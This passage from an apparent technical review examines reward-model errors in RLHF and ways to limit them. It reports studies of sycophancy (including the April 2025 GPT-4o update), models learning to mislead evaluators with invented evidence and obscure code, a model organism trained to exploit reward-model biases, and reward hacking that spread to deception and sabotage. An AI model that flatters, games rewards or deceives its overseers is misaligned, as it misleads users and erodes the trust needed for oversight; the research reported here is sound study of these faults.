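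*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a similarly strong correlation in a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, because people often do prefer more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out. A better test for error than correlation is whether length can make a reward model choose a wrong answer over a correct one.

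Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five public reward models in *One Bias After Another*. For each school maths problem, they had a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180 and a padded correct one of about 480. A reward model free of length bias would choose the correct answer over the wrong one just as often when the correct answer was padded.

The oldest of the five reward models, built from a model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, but it often chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer reward models had the opposite fault and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues conclude that this could overcorrect, but they inferred the cause from finished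 reward models and didn't retrain any on unselected data.

Length bias seems weaker than it was. In the 2026 tests, the average absolute correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt was 0.10 on general instructions and 0.08 on maths problems, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the 2023 experiments. The comparison is rough because the prompts and generators differed. The 2026 tests also covered only reward models, so they don't show how long a generator's answers would become after training against one.

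### Hedging, writing style and stray spaces

Fein and colleagues also found that adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. Training on such scores would favour guesses presented as facts.

Scores also depended on where the correct option appeared in a list and on which language model's writing an answer resembled. Fein and colleagues measured this resemblance by calculating how probable each answer was under one language model compared with a panel of others. Its correlation with the score averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for particular language models. They suggest that reward models learn to recognise the styles of the models that wrote much of their training data.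 Answer quality could explain some of the correlation, because the models whose styles score well may also give better answers.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* used a language model to propose and refine guesses about what a reward model overrates. It found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often mistakenly favoured answers with redundant spacing or invented content. The bias towards invented content could have started in the labels, because a hurried labeller might miss an invented fact. Labellers have little reason to like extra spaces, so that bias more likely arose when the reward model was fitted.

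### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with what the user believes even when it is wrong. Human labels are one source of it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. Labellers may find such an answer kinder, or they may share the user's mistake.

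Shapira and colleagues work out when this preference reaches the reward model. Take every pair in which one answer endorses a false belief and the other corrects it, and let P be the probability that labellers prefer the endorsement. With unlimited labels that fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average score is higher for endorsements than for corrections exactly when the average of

log( P / (1 − P) )

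over those pairs is positive.

This average can be negative even if labellers prefer the endorsement in most pairs, because a few very persuasive corrections can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. Suppose labellers prefer the endorsement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. The average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ −0.11, so corrections score higher overall.

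When the average is positive, training can turn a modest preference into near-constant behaviour. Suppose a generator endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time, and labellers prefer the endorsement 62% of the time. Endorsements then score about 0.5 higher. At the optimum of training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the odds of endorsement are multiplied by e^(0.5/0.1) ≈ 148, so the generator would endorse the claim about 97% of the time.

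To measure how often public reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake, the team added a mistaken user belief to factual questions. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with the reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

Shapira and colleagues then let a reward model choose among ordinary answers. Selecting from more samples made the chosen answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured endorsement, and less likely on the others. This experiment shows that selecting on the score can increase or reduce sycophancy, but it doesn't establish where the fault in the scores came from. A generator trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version before PPO, but that comparison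 doesn't isolate the reward's contribution. They describe most earlier evidence linking RLHF to sycophancy as observational.

Fein and colleagues measured the same fault more strictly by using only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. Once the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models sided with it at these rates:

| Reward model | Sided with the user's wrong answer |
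| --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 63% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% |

Labels can't be the only cause of these differences. The three Skywork reward models shared a training pipeline, so the gap between 24% and 43% must come largely from the language models they were built from. The training recipe also matters, since the AllenAI and Skywork reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B differ by 27 points.

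### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

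OpenAI had supplemented its existing rewards with one based on user labels, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. It considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

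A new reward can have this effect without being very large. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's main reward by 1 point and raises its feedback reward by 2 points. With weights of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on the feedback reward, a flattering answer loses 0.4 points overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gains 0.2 points, and training begins to favour flattery. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI didn't publish its weights.

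User ratings may also be especially prone to this fault, because the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that this produces more sycophancy than independent labelling does, since a user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to approve of answers that agree with it.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned with tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited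 to catching sycophantic answers that users liked.

OpenAI inferred this cause afterwards. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account days later, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data, may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the feedback reward, which would have been the most direct test.

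### Wrong answers that convince people

Some faults are easy to notice in a generator's output. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite two earlier examples caused by hand-written scoring rules. A boat in a computer game went in circles hitting the same target, and a summarisation model trained on ROUGE, a formula for word overlap, wrote barely readable summaries. In their own experiments, they looked for errors that people would miss.

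The experiments used two tasks with known answers, so that correctness could be measured separately from approval. In the reading task, a generator read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several people with no time limit had already determined which answer was right. In the programming task, code counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

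The team trained seven-billion-parameter generators with PPO, using three rewards. For the reading task, they fitted one reward model to people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and another to users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they wrote a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, people had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

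Then 35 paid readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether each answer came from the generator before or after RLHF. The table gives their error rates. The last column covers only problems that both generators got wrong.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
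| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reward model, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness hardly improved. The 58.5% error rate on the reading task is worse than chance, since readers were choosing between two answers. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because readers used their full three minutes before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the newer programs and wrote slightly more tests.

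After RLHF, the reading generator invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming generator's incorrect code became more tangled and harder to read, so evaluators relied on running their own tests. Some incorrect programs passed all of these tests, which the generator had never seen. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the problem's full test set. The program written before RLHF failed the evaluator's tests, although it passed 58.3% of the full set.

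As a control, Wen and colleagues trained generators on true correctness. Those generators became more accurate, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. This is good experimental evidence that the imperfect rewards, and not PPO alone, caused the problem. In the reading task, the control replaced both the labels and the reward models, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from each. The programming task had no reward model, and the fault was in a hand-written rule that the team had designed to imitate how people check code.

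Human misjudgement could plausibly have caused the reading errors. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people missed subtle mistakes and approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, flattering or long. Evaluators with more time or expertise might have caught more errors. The generators were also small by current standards.

### Exploiting errors that training never rewarded

A generator may also learn a general habit of producing whatever the reward model seems to score highly. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by deliberately training a model to have this habit. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and repeats it with Llama 3.3 70B.

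Training in one experiment began with synthetic documents that attributed 52 invented biases to reward models. One supposed bias was giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on detecting what fine-tuning has taught a model, describes the biases as false beliefs put into the model, so the experiment doesn't show that real reward models favour chocolate in recipes.

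In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues then rewarded the model for acting on 46 of the biases and held back five others. A language model counted how many biases each answer exploited, and this count was the reward, so training used neither human labels nor an ordinary reward model. The team paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

DPO made the model exploit both the biases it had been rewarded for and the five held back, according to a language-model judge. The model had read about the held-back biases in the documents, but training had never rewarded it for acting on them. SFT on only the high-scoring answers made the model exploit the rewarded biases more and the held-back ones less. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that imperfect filtering left in examples where a held-back bias applied but the answer ignored it, and SFT would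 have taught the model to do the same.

A harder test used biases that had not appeared in training. The model read news articles, one of which described a new preference, and then answered a question about another article. The researchers compared how often the model followed the preference when the article attributed it to reward models versus someone else, such as an academic reviewer. Over training, this difference grew by 11 percentage points for the original Anthropic model but only slightly for the Llama model, where the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped.

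These experiments show that exploitation can spread to errors that training did not reward, at least when the model has been told about them. Ordinary training doesn't include documents listing the reward model's faults, so the experiments give little idea of how often this happens in practice.

### Cheating on code and wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a study of what else a model learns when it is rewarded for code that passes the check without solving the problem. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. Models that learned to cheat could also become deceptive and carry out sabotage.

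Strict instructions not to cheat made this wider misbehaviour more likely. This may be because rewarding a model for cheating against instructions also trains it to disobey.

Anthropic ran this as a training experiment, so it gives stronger evidence about cause than OpenAI's later explanation of the GPT-4o update does. The main reason for caution is that the hints helped the model find exploits. Without hints, a model might discover fewer exploits or learn something different from the ones it found. The Llama replication of Marks and colleagues' work supports part of the idea, that training on some exploits can lead to others, but it measured the use of invented biases and did not test for sabotage.

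## How is ground-truth data used to keep training on target?

Developers can use ground-truth labels to limit the effect of reward-model errors when preparing the starting model, defining the generator's loss, computing the reward, and deciding when to stop training. Each use constrains the generator with specific data, such as a set of demonstrations or the known answers to maths problems, but gives little protection on outputs that those labels don't cover.

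### Staying close to the reference model

The most common safeguard is the KL penalty, which keeps the generator near the reference model. Labels affect the penalty only through the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that produced the reference model. Where that model is wrong, the penalty discourages the generator from correcting the mistake.

Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer to a question 10% of the time. A generator that always gives the correct answer has a KL divergence of log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 on that prompt, so with β = 0.1 the KL penalty subtracts 0.23 from its reward. A generator that always gives one particular wrong answer, which the reference model also gives 10% of the time, receives the same penalty. Only the reward can favour one answer over the other. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) say in *Helping or Herding?* that developers want the generator to diverge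 from the reference model wherever they can be confident of an improvement.

Stiennon's team varied the strength of the penalty when training summarisation models and had people judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model predicted continued improvement.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a seven-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judgement. When they trained against a single reward model fitted to noisy labels, they needed a penalty of β = 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and this penalty also lowered the final gold score considerably.

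Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a different anchor for its language model Kimi K2. Its developers sampled several answers to each prompt and minimised the average of

( r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ · log( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) )²,

where r̄(x) is the average reward of those answers and π_old is the version of the generator that wrote them. The loss for an answer reaches zero when its log-probability has changed by its advantage divided by τ, so a larger τ means smaller steps. Each new batch comes from a newer π_old, so this term limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the starting model.

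### Adding a supervised loss

During reinforcement learning, InstructGPT got worse at several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues countered this by mixing GPT-3's pretraining text into the last stage of training. To the usual KL-penalised reward, they added

γ · average of log π(t),

where t is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets the weight of this ordinary next-token objective.

One of the values of γ tested reversed the declines on two reading-comprehension tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, while reducing reward only slightly. Raising the KL penalty instead reduced reward much more and never fully restored either score. The final models still scored below GPT-3 on both tests and on translation.

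Mixing in web text helped the generator keep its earlier language skills, but it didn't hold the generator to anyone's judgement of quality, because web text is not a record of good answers. The mix made little difference to labellers' preferences between outputs. Kimi K2's developers used the same kind of loss on hand-picked, high-quality examples, which is closer to constraining the model with demonstrations. They wanted to keep K2 from forgetting those examples and from overfitting the tasks in its reinforcement learning.

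A supervised loss can also steady DPO, which can move probability to outputs that nobody has compared. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, propose a method called RPO that adds supervised fine-tuning on the chosen output y⁺:

loss = DPO loss − η · log π(y⁺|x).

In one example, a prompt has three possible outputs, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the only label marks a as better than b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has no probability, however the rest is divided. A generator that outputs a and c half the time each therefore minimizes the loss, even though its average true reward is 0.5, below the reference model's 0.675. The added term is lowest when a has all the probability, which raises the average to 1.

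The extra term follows from a cautious choice of reward function. Many reward functions fit a limited set of comparisons about equally well. Liu and colleagues look for one that fits them and minimises the generator's gain over a baseline, such as the chosen outputs. For any reward function, the best KL-penalised generator achieves the value β · log Z(x), and DPO's formula for the chosen output's reward contains the same term. Subtracting that reward from the generator's value cancels the term and leaves −β · log π(y⁺|x) plus a constant. Minimising the gain is therefore the same as fine-tuning on the chosen output.

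In theory, the generator does about as well as any generator whose outputs the comparisons cover, with an error that shrinks as 1/√N for N comparisons. Liu and colleagues applied the method to two series of seven-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models, and it beat DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. Language models grade the answers on both tests, so these results don't establish that people would prefer the models' answers. The method also raises the probability of the chosen output even when both outputs in the pair are bad.

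### Refitting the reward model on new labels

As training changes the generator, its outputs drift away from those that labellers compared. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes this mismatch as a major bottleneck. The direct way to keep training tied to people's judgement of current outputs is to pause it, have people compare new outputs from the generator, add those comparisons to the dataset, refit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and continue.

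Labels on the trained model's outputs can reveal a flaw that labels on the original model's outputs almost never show. Suppose one output in 10,000 from the original model has a flaw that the reward model overrates, and training has raised that share to 5%. A comparison can expose the flaw only if exactly one of its two outputs has it. If the two outputs are sampled independently and a share p of outputs have the flaw, the probability of this is 2p(1 − p). About one of 6,000 original comparisons could therefore expose the flaw, compared with about 95 of 1,000 new ones.

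If training continued until 98% of outputs had the flaw, only about 4% of new pairs would include one output with the flaw and one without it. Developers should therefore collect new labels before most outputs have the flaw, or pair new outputs with older ones.

Christiano's work on Pong is evidence that reward models need fresh labels during training. The true reward was the programmed game score, but agents whose labels were all collected at the start played extremely long rallies. For language models, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic refitted reward models about once a week on new human comparisons in 2022 and reported better models as a result.

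Some methods try to update the reward model without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses importance weighting, which gives more weight to old comparisons whose outputs the generator has become more likely to write. In the standard form, a pair counts four times as much in the loss if the generator is now twice as likely to write each of its two outputs. The paper reports better results than standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot data. But reweighting can't supply judgements about kinds of output missing from the original comparisons.

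*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model the generator's hidden states (its internal activations) so that the scores adapt as the generator changes. As an example of what can go wrong, the paper describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Hidden states can show that the generator has changed, but someone still has to judge whether an apology was appropriate.

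### Combining a checker with a learned score

Many pipelines need both verifiable rewards and a reward model. The simplest arrangement gives each prompt one kind of reward, as in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025), a paper on models that handle images and text:

r(x, y) = the rule-based verdict, if a program can check the answer;
r(x, y) = the reward model's score, otherwise.

One version scores outputs for open-ended prompts by their similarity to a reference answer, so the label still has some influence where no exact check exists.

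*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) showed that one training run can use both verifiable rewards and a reward model. Its batches mixed samples from 100,000 maths prompts, scored with a verifiable reward, and 50,000 chat prompts, scored by a reward model. To choose a checkpoint, the team averaged the two rewards on validation prompts. Because the chat reward was a learned score, this method could miss overoptimization of that score.

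Prompts with checkable answers may not always need a verifier. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a single reward model scored both maths and chat prompts, and the generator kept the gains in maths while adding most of the gains on open-ended tasks. Smaller reward models did about as well on Arena-Hard. However, a language model judges that test, so the open-ended result shows that training against one model raised the scores given by another.

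When each prompt has only one kind of reward, the known answers don't directly affect how the chat outputs score. Developers can instead apply both rewards to the same output, but a plain weighted sum can make training favour a wrong answer over a correct one. Suppose the reward is 0.5v + 0.5s, where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the reward model's score. A correct answer with s = 1 gets 1.0, while a wrong answer with s = 3 gets 1.5.

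*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that such sums performed poorly with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the rule-based reward. Its method, HERO, anchors the learned score to the verifier's verdict. A simple way to do this would be to rescale s to between 0 and 0.5 and add it to v. Every correct answer would then score higher than every wrong one, and the reward model would only rank answers with the same verdict. On problems with hard-to-check answers, HERO scored 56.5, compared with 54.0 and 54.5 for training with two model-based verifiers.

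Verma (2026) describes a similar fix in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. When a search agent learned to exploit a reward with several components, he made the reward depend on whether the answer was correct. The book is self-published and covers runs on one or a few GPUs, so this is practical experience more than a controlled test.

Developers can also split the grading of a single answer between a program and a judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tags each criterion in a rubric as checkable or not. A program scores the checkable criteria by comparing details such as a date or a multiple-choice letter with the stored correct value, and a judge that understands language scores the rest. The model that writes the rubric can choose only checks suited to the task, such as a text match when the task is to read words in an image. Known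 answers then constrain the scores for checkable criteria, but the judge's mistakes can still affect the others. Kimi K2's developers added a separate check for outputs that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

### Training the critic on checkable answers

For creative writing and other tasks without a checkable answer, Kimi K2 acted as the critic of its own outputs. Before reinforcement learning, the developers fine-tuned this critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During training, the critic compared pairs of K2's answers against rubrics, some of which human annotators had written for particular kinds of request. The resulting rankings served as rewards.

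The developers kept updating the critic with results from checkable tasks. K2 attempted problems that had verifiable rewards, and the critic learned from the verdicts on those attempts. A simple version of such an update would take a correct answer and a wrong answer to the same problem and minimise

−log σ( c(correct) − c(wrong) ),

where c is the critic's score. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a program's verdict in place of a person's preference. The labels come from the current generator's outputs and cost little, so the critic gets fresh data throughout training.

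K2's developers claim that this also grounds the critic's subjective judgements. This is plausible because noticing a contradiction or a false step helps in judging an essay as well as a proof. But a critic could rank every maths answer correctly and still prefer a flattering letter to an honest one, because the maths verdicts contain no information about flattery. K2's published test scores don't separate the critic's contribution from the rest of training. A direct test would have people compare answers to open-ended prompts and measure whether the updated critic agrees with them more often than a frozen copy does.

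### Ensembles, cautious scoring and score limits

Developers can also treat existing scores more cautiously, without adding any human judgement or known answer. One method is to train an ensemble, which is a group of reward models whose scores developers combine. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds and tried three rules:

- the mean of the scores;
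- the lowest score;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose the five reward models score a flawed answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all of them score a better answer 1.5. The flawed answer wins under the first rule because its mean is 2. It loses under both cautious rules because its lowest score is 1 and its penalised score, with λ = 0.5 and a variance of 4, is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.

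The cautious rules prevented overoptimization, as measured by the gold model, in best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. The mean did not prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With these noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In PPO, the cautious rules only reduced overoptimization, but adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in gold score.

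Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with reward models trained on human comparisons of summaries and assistant answers. They pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, then fine-tuned each five times. The resulting reward models had almost the same accuracy on data like their training data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, they ranked a different output first more than half the time.

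An ensemble therefore helps more when its members were pretrained differently. On summaries, best-of-n with such an ensemble beat the SFT model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Models, rather than people, judged the outputs. The win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. The team found more overoptimization after reinforcement learning when it used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the comparisons, as the judge.

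Some flaws survived because every member of the ensemble overrated them. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected assistant answers, but after training against the ensemble they made up roughly 50% of answers. Summaries doubled in length, and a generator trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models tend to disagree on cases near their training data and to make the same mistake far from it. If all five models score a bad answer 6, the mean and the minimum are both 6 and the variance is zero.

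*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one network with several output layers to save memory and time. In early experiments, this worked as well as a full ensemble. But the members share nearly all their weights, and the pretraining results suggest they will also share many mistakes.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a shared error costs. If J judges have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as reliable as the mean of

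J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, four judges count as 1.6 and a hundred count as 1.98, and no number of judges can count as more than 2. In tests with real reward models, four counted as about 1.5. That figure may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model, and any noise in its scores looks like an error that all four judges share.

They also prove that the judges' scores can't reveal a shared error. Suppose answers with lists are all one point worse than anyone thought. Every judge's error on those answers is then one point larger, but the scores and the disagreement between them don't change. Only outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a known answer, can expose the error.

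In one experiment, five judges chose among 32 answers to each school maths problem from a very small generator, and a program checked whether the choices were correct. Averaging all five judges picked a correct answer 10% of the time, about 2.8 percentage points more than using one judge. None of the more elaborate rules did reliably better than the plain average. However, the generator was so weak that only 41% of the problems had any correct answer to choose, which left little room for differences between the rules.

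Capping scores limits the reward for a single mistake. In the earlier example, the reference model writes a bad output once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 10 while scoring good outputs 1. With β = 1, the target of training gives the bad output 45% of the probability, and capping scores at 2 reduces this to 0.03%. With β = 0.1, however, the bad output still gets 69% with the cap. The cap also removes any difference in score between outputs that deserve more than 2.

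### Testing on held-out human judgements

People have judged the results of only some of these measures.

| Measure | What it holds the generator to | What judged the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty | The reference model | People, for summaries; gold models |
| Pretraining mix | Ordinary text | People; tests with known answers |
| Supervised loss added to DPO | Chosen outputs | Language models |
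| New labels on current outputs | Human judgements of those outputs | People; programmed game scores |
| Checker combined with a learned score | Known answers, where they exist | Known answers; language models |
| Critic updated on checkable tasks | Known answers, indirectly | No separate test for Kimi K2 |
| Ensembles and cautious scoring | Nothing beyond the original labels | Gold models; a language model; known maths answers |

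The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating a finished generator with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. InstructGPT's developers tested it on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training, and hired new labellers who had produced none of the training labels. Both the new labellers and the training labellers strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, so the generator had not just learned the tastes of the labellers who trained it.

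Held-out labellers' judgments can still have the same faults as the training labels. InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they told labellers to reward humility. New labellers given the same instructions might also approve of the hedging.

Developers can also use human evaluation to decide when to stop training. They save checkpoints along the way, have people compare each one's outputs with those of a fixed baseline, and keep the checkpoint with the highest win rate. This can catch a fall in quality that the proxy reward does not reflect.

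The winning checkpoint's score is too high on average, for the same reason that the top score in best-of-n sampling is. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 60%, and people make 400 comparisons for each. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. The highest of the ten results will average about 64%, even though no checkpoint is better than the others. Reusing the same prompts and labellers makes this worse, because developers also start to choose data and settings that happen to suit them. An unbiased estimate needs new comparisons on prompts that were not used for selection.

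Small tests make selection especially unreliable. Verma reports that a ranking of models based on 36 samples changed when he expanded the test to 500. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 with 500.

A second reward model can be a cheaper way to check whether training is going off target between human tests. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the models to train the generator. The two models' scores diverged as the generator moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models were built from language models pretrained on the same data, so the gap may have understated how far training had gone off target.

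The following budget is illustrative. Suppose a team can afford 10,000 human comparisons and divides them like this:

| Use | Comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| Fitting the first reward model | 6,000 |
| Refitting it twice on new outputs | 2,000 |
| Choosing among five checkpoints, with 200 comparisons each | 1,000 |
| Testing the chosen checkpoint | 1,000 |

At a win rate near 50%, each checkpoint's result has a standard error of 3.5 points. If all five checkpoints are equally good, the best result will overstate the true win rate by about 4 points on average. The final test doesn't have this bias, and its 95% margin of error is about 3 points.

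Moving the last 1,000 comparisons into the first reward model would gain very little. Aouad's team found with a gold model that the achievable improvement grows as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If that pattern holds here, going from 6,000 comparisons to 7,000 increases the improvement by less than 1%. The 2,000 refitting labels are also hard to replace, because each batch of 1,000 could contain dozens of examples of a flaw that barely appears in the first 6,000.

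Each set of final test prompts works only once. If the team dislikes the result, changes the training and tests again on the same prompts, those prompts have become part of the selection process. The next test needs new prompts and another 1,000 comparisons.

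## What can replace ground-truth labels where none can be had?

When developers can't get true labels for a task, they can train on substitutes, such as a weaker model's judgements or the majority answer among the generator's own attempts. They still need some true labels to tell whether the substitute is accurate.

Ground-truth labels can be unavailable for different reasons. Some answers take too much work to check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Other tasks are beyond the labeller's competence, so extra time wouldn't help. Someone who can't follow a proof can still mark it right or wrong, but training on such marks can teach a generator to write convincing errors. There may also be no single correct label, because people can understand every answer and still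 disagree about which is best, as they might over how blunt advice should be.

### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose three people rank three replies to the same request.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model that matched every majority would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which no set of numbers can satisfy. Each rater is consistent, so the cycle comes from pooling their choices. More careful labelling wouldn't remove it.

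If the raters compare all three pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the replies get equal scores. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the real split is two to one. Training the generator with these scores doesn't favour any of the replies, which may be fair.

The result is worse if nobody compares A with C. The reward model can then fit the other two pairs exactly by scoring A log 2 ≈ 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. This puts A 1.39 above C, which predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only one rater in three does. Held-out comparisons of the same two pairs would not reveal this error. Developers would have to collect the missing comparison and record which rater made each choice. They could also fit a separate reward model to each rater, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences.

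### Labels from a weaker model

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for the human labeller, they used a small model. They fine-tuned it on ground-truth labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on ground truth. They called its accuracy the strong ceiling and defined the performance gap recovered (PGR) as

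PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10/20 = 0.5. A student that only copied the weak model would have a PGR of 0.

The team used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest with about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions with known answers, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On the task closest to RLHF, predicting the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered only about 10%.

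A student can beat its teacher because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires. If the teacher's mistakes have no pattern the student can learn, the simplest pattern that fits the labels is the correct one. If the mistakes do follow a pattern, such as a bias toward long answers, the student can learn that too. In the reward-model task, the accuracy of students with much weaker teachers often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding the peak requires ground-truth labels.

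To discourage copying, the team added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. In some other settings, it helped little or did harm. The research group EleutherAI later tested several proposed improvements, and only a confidence term like this one showed possible signs of helping consistently.

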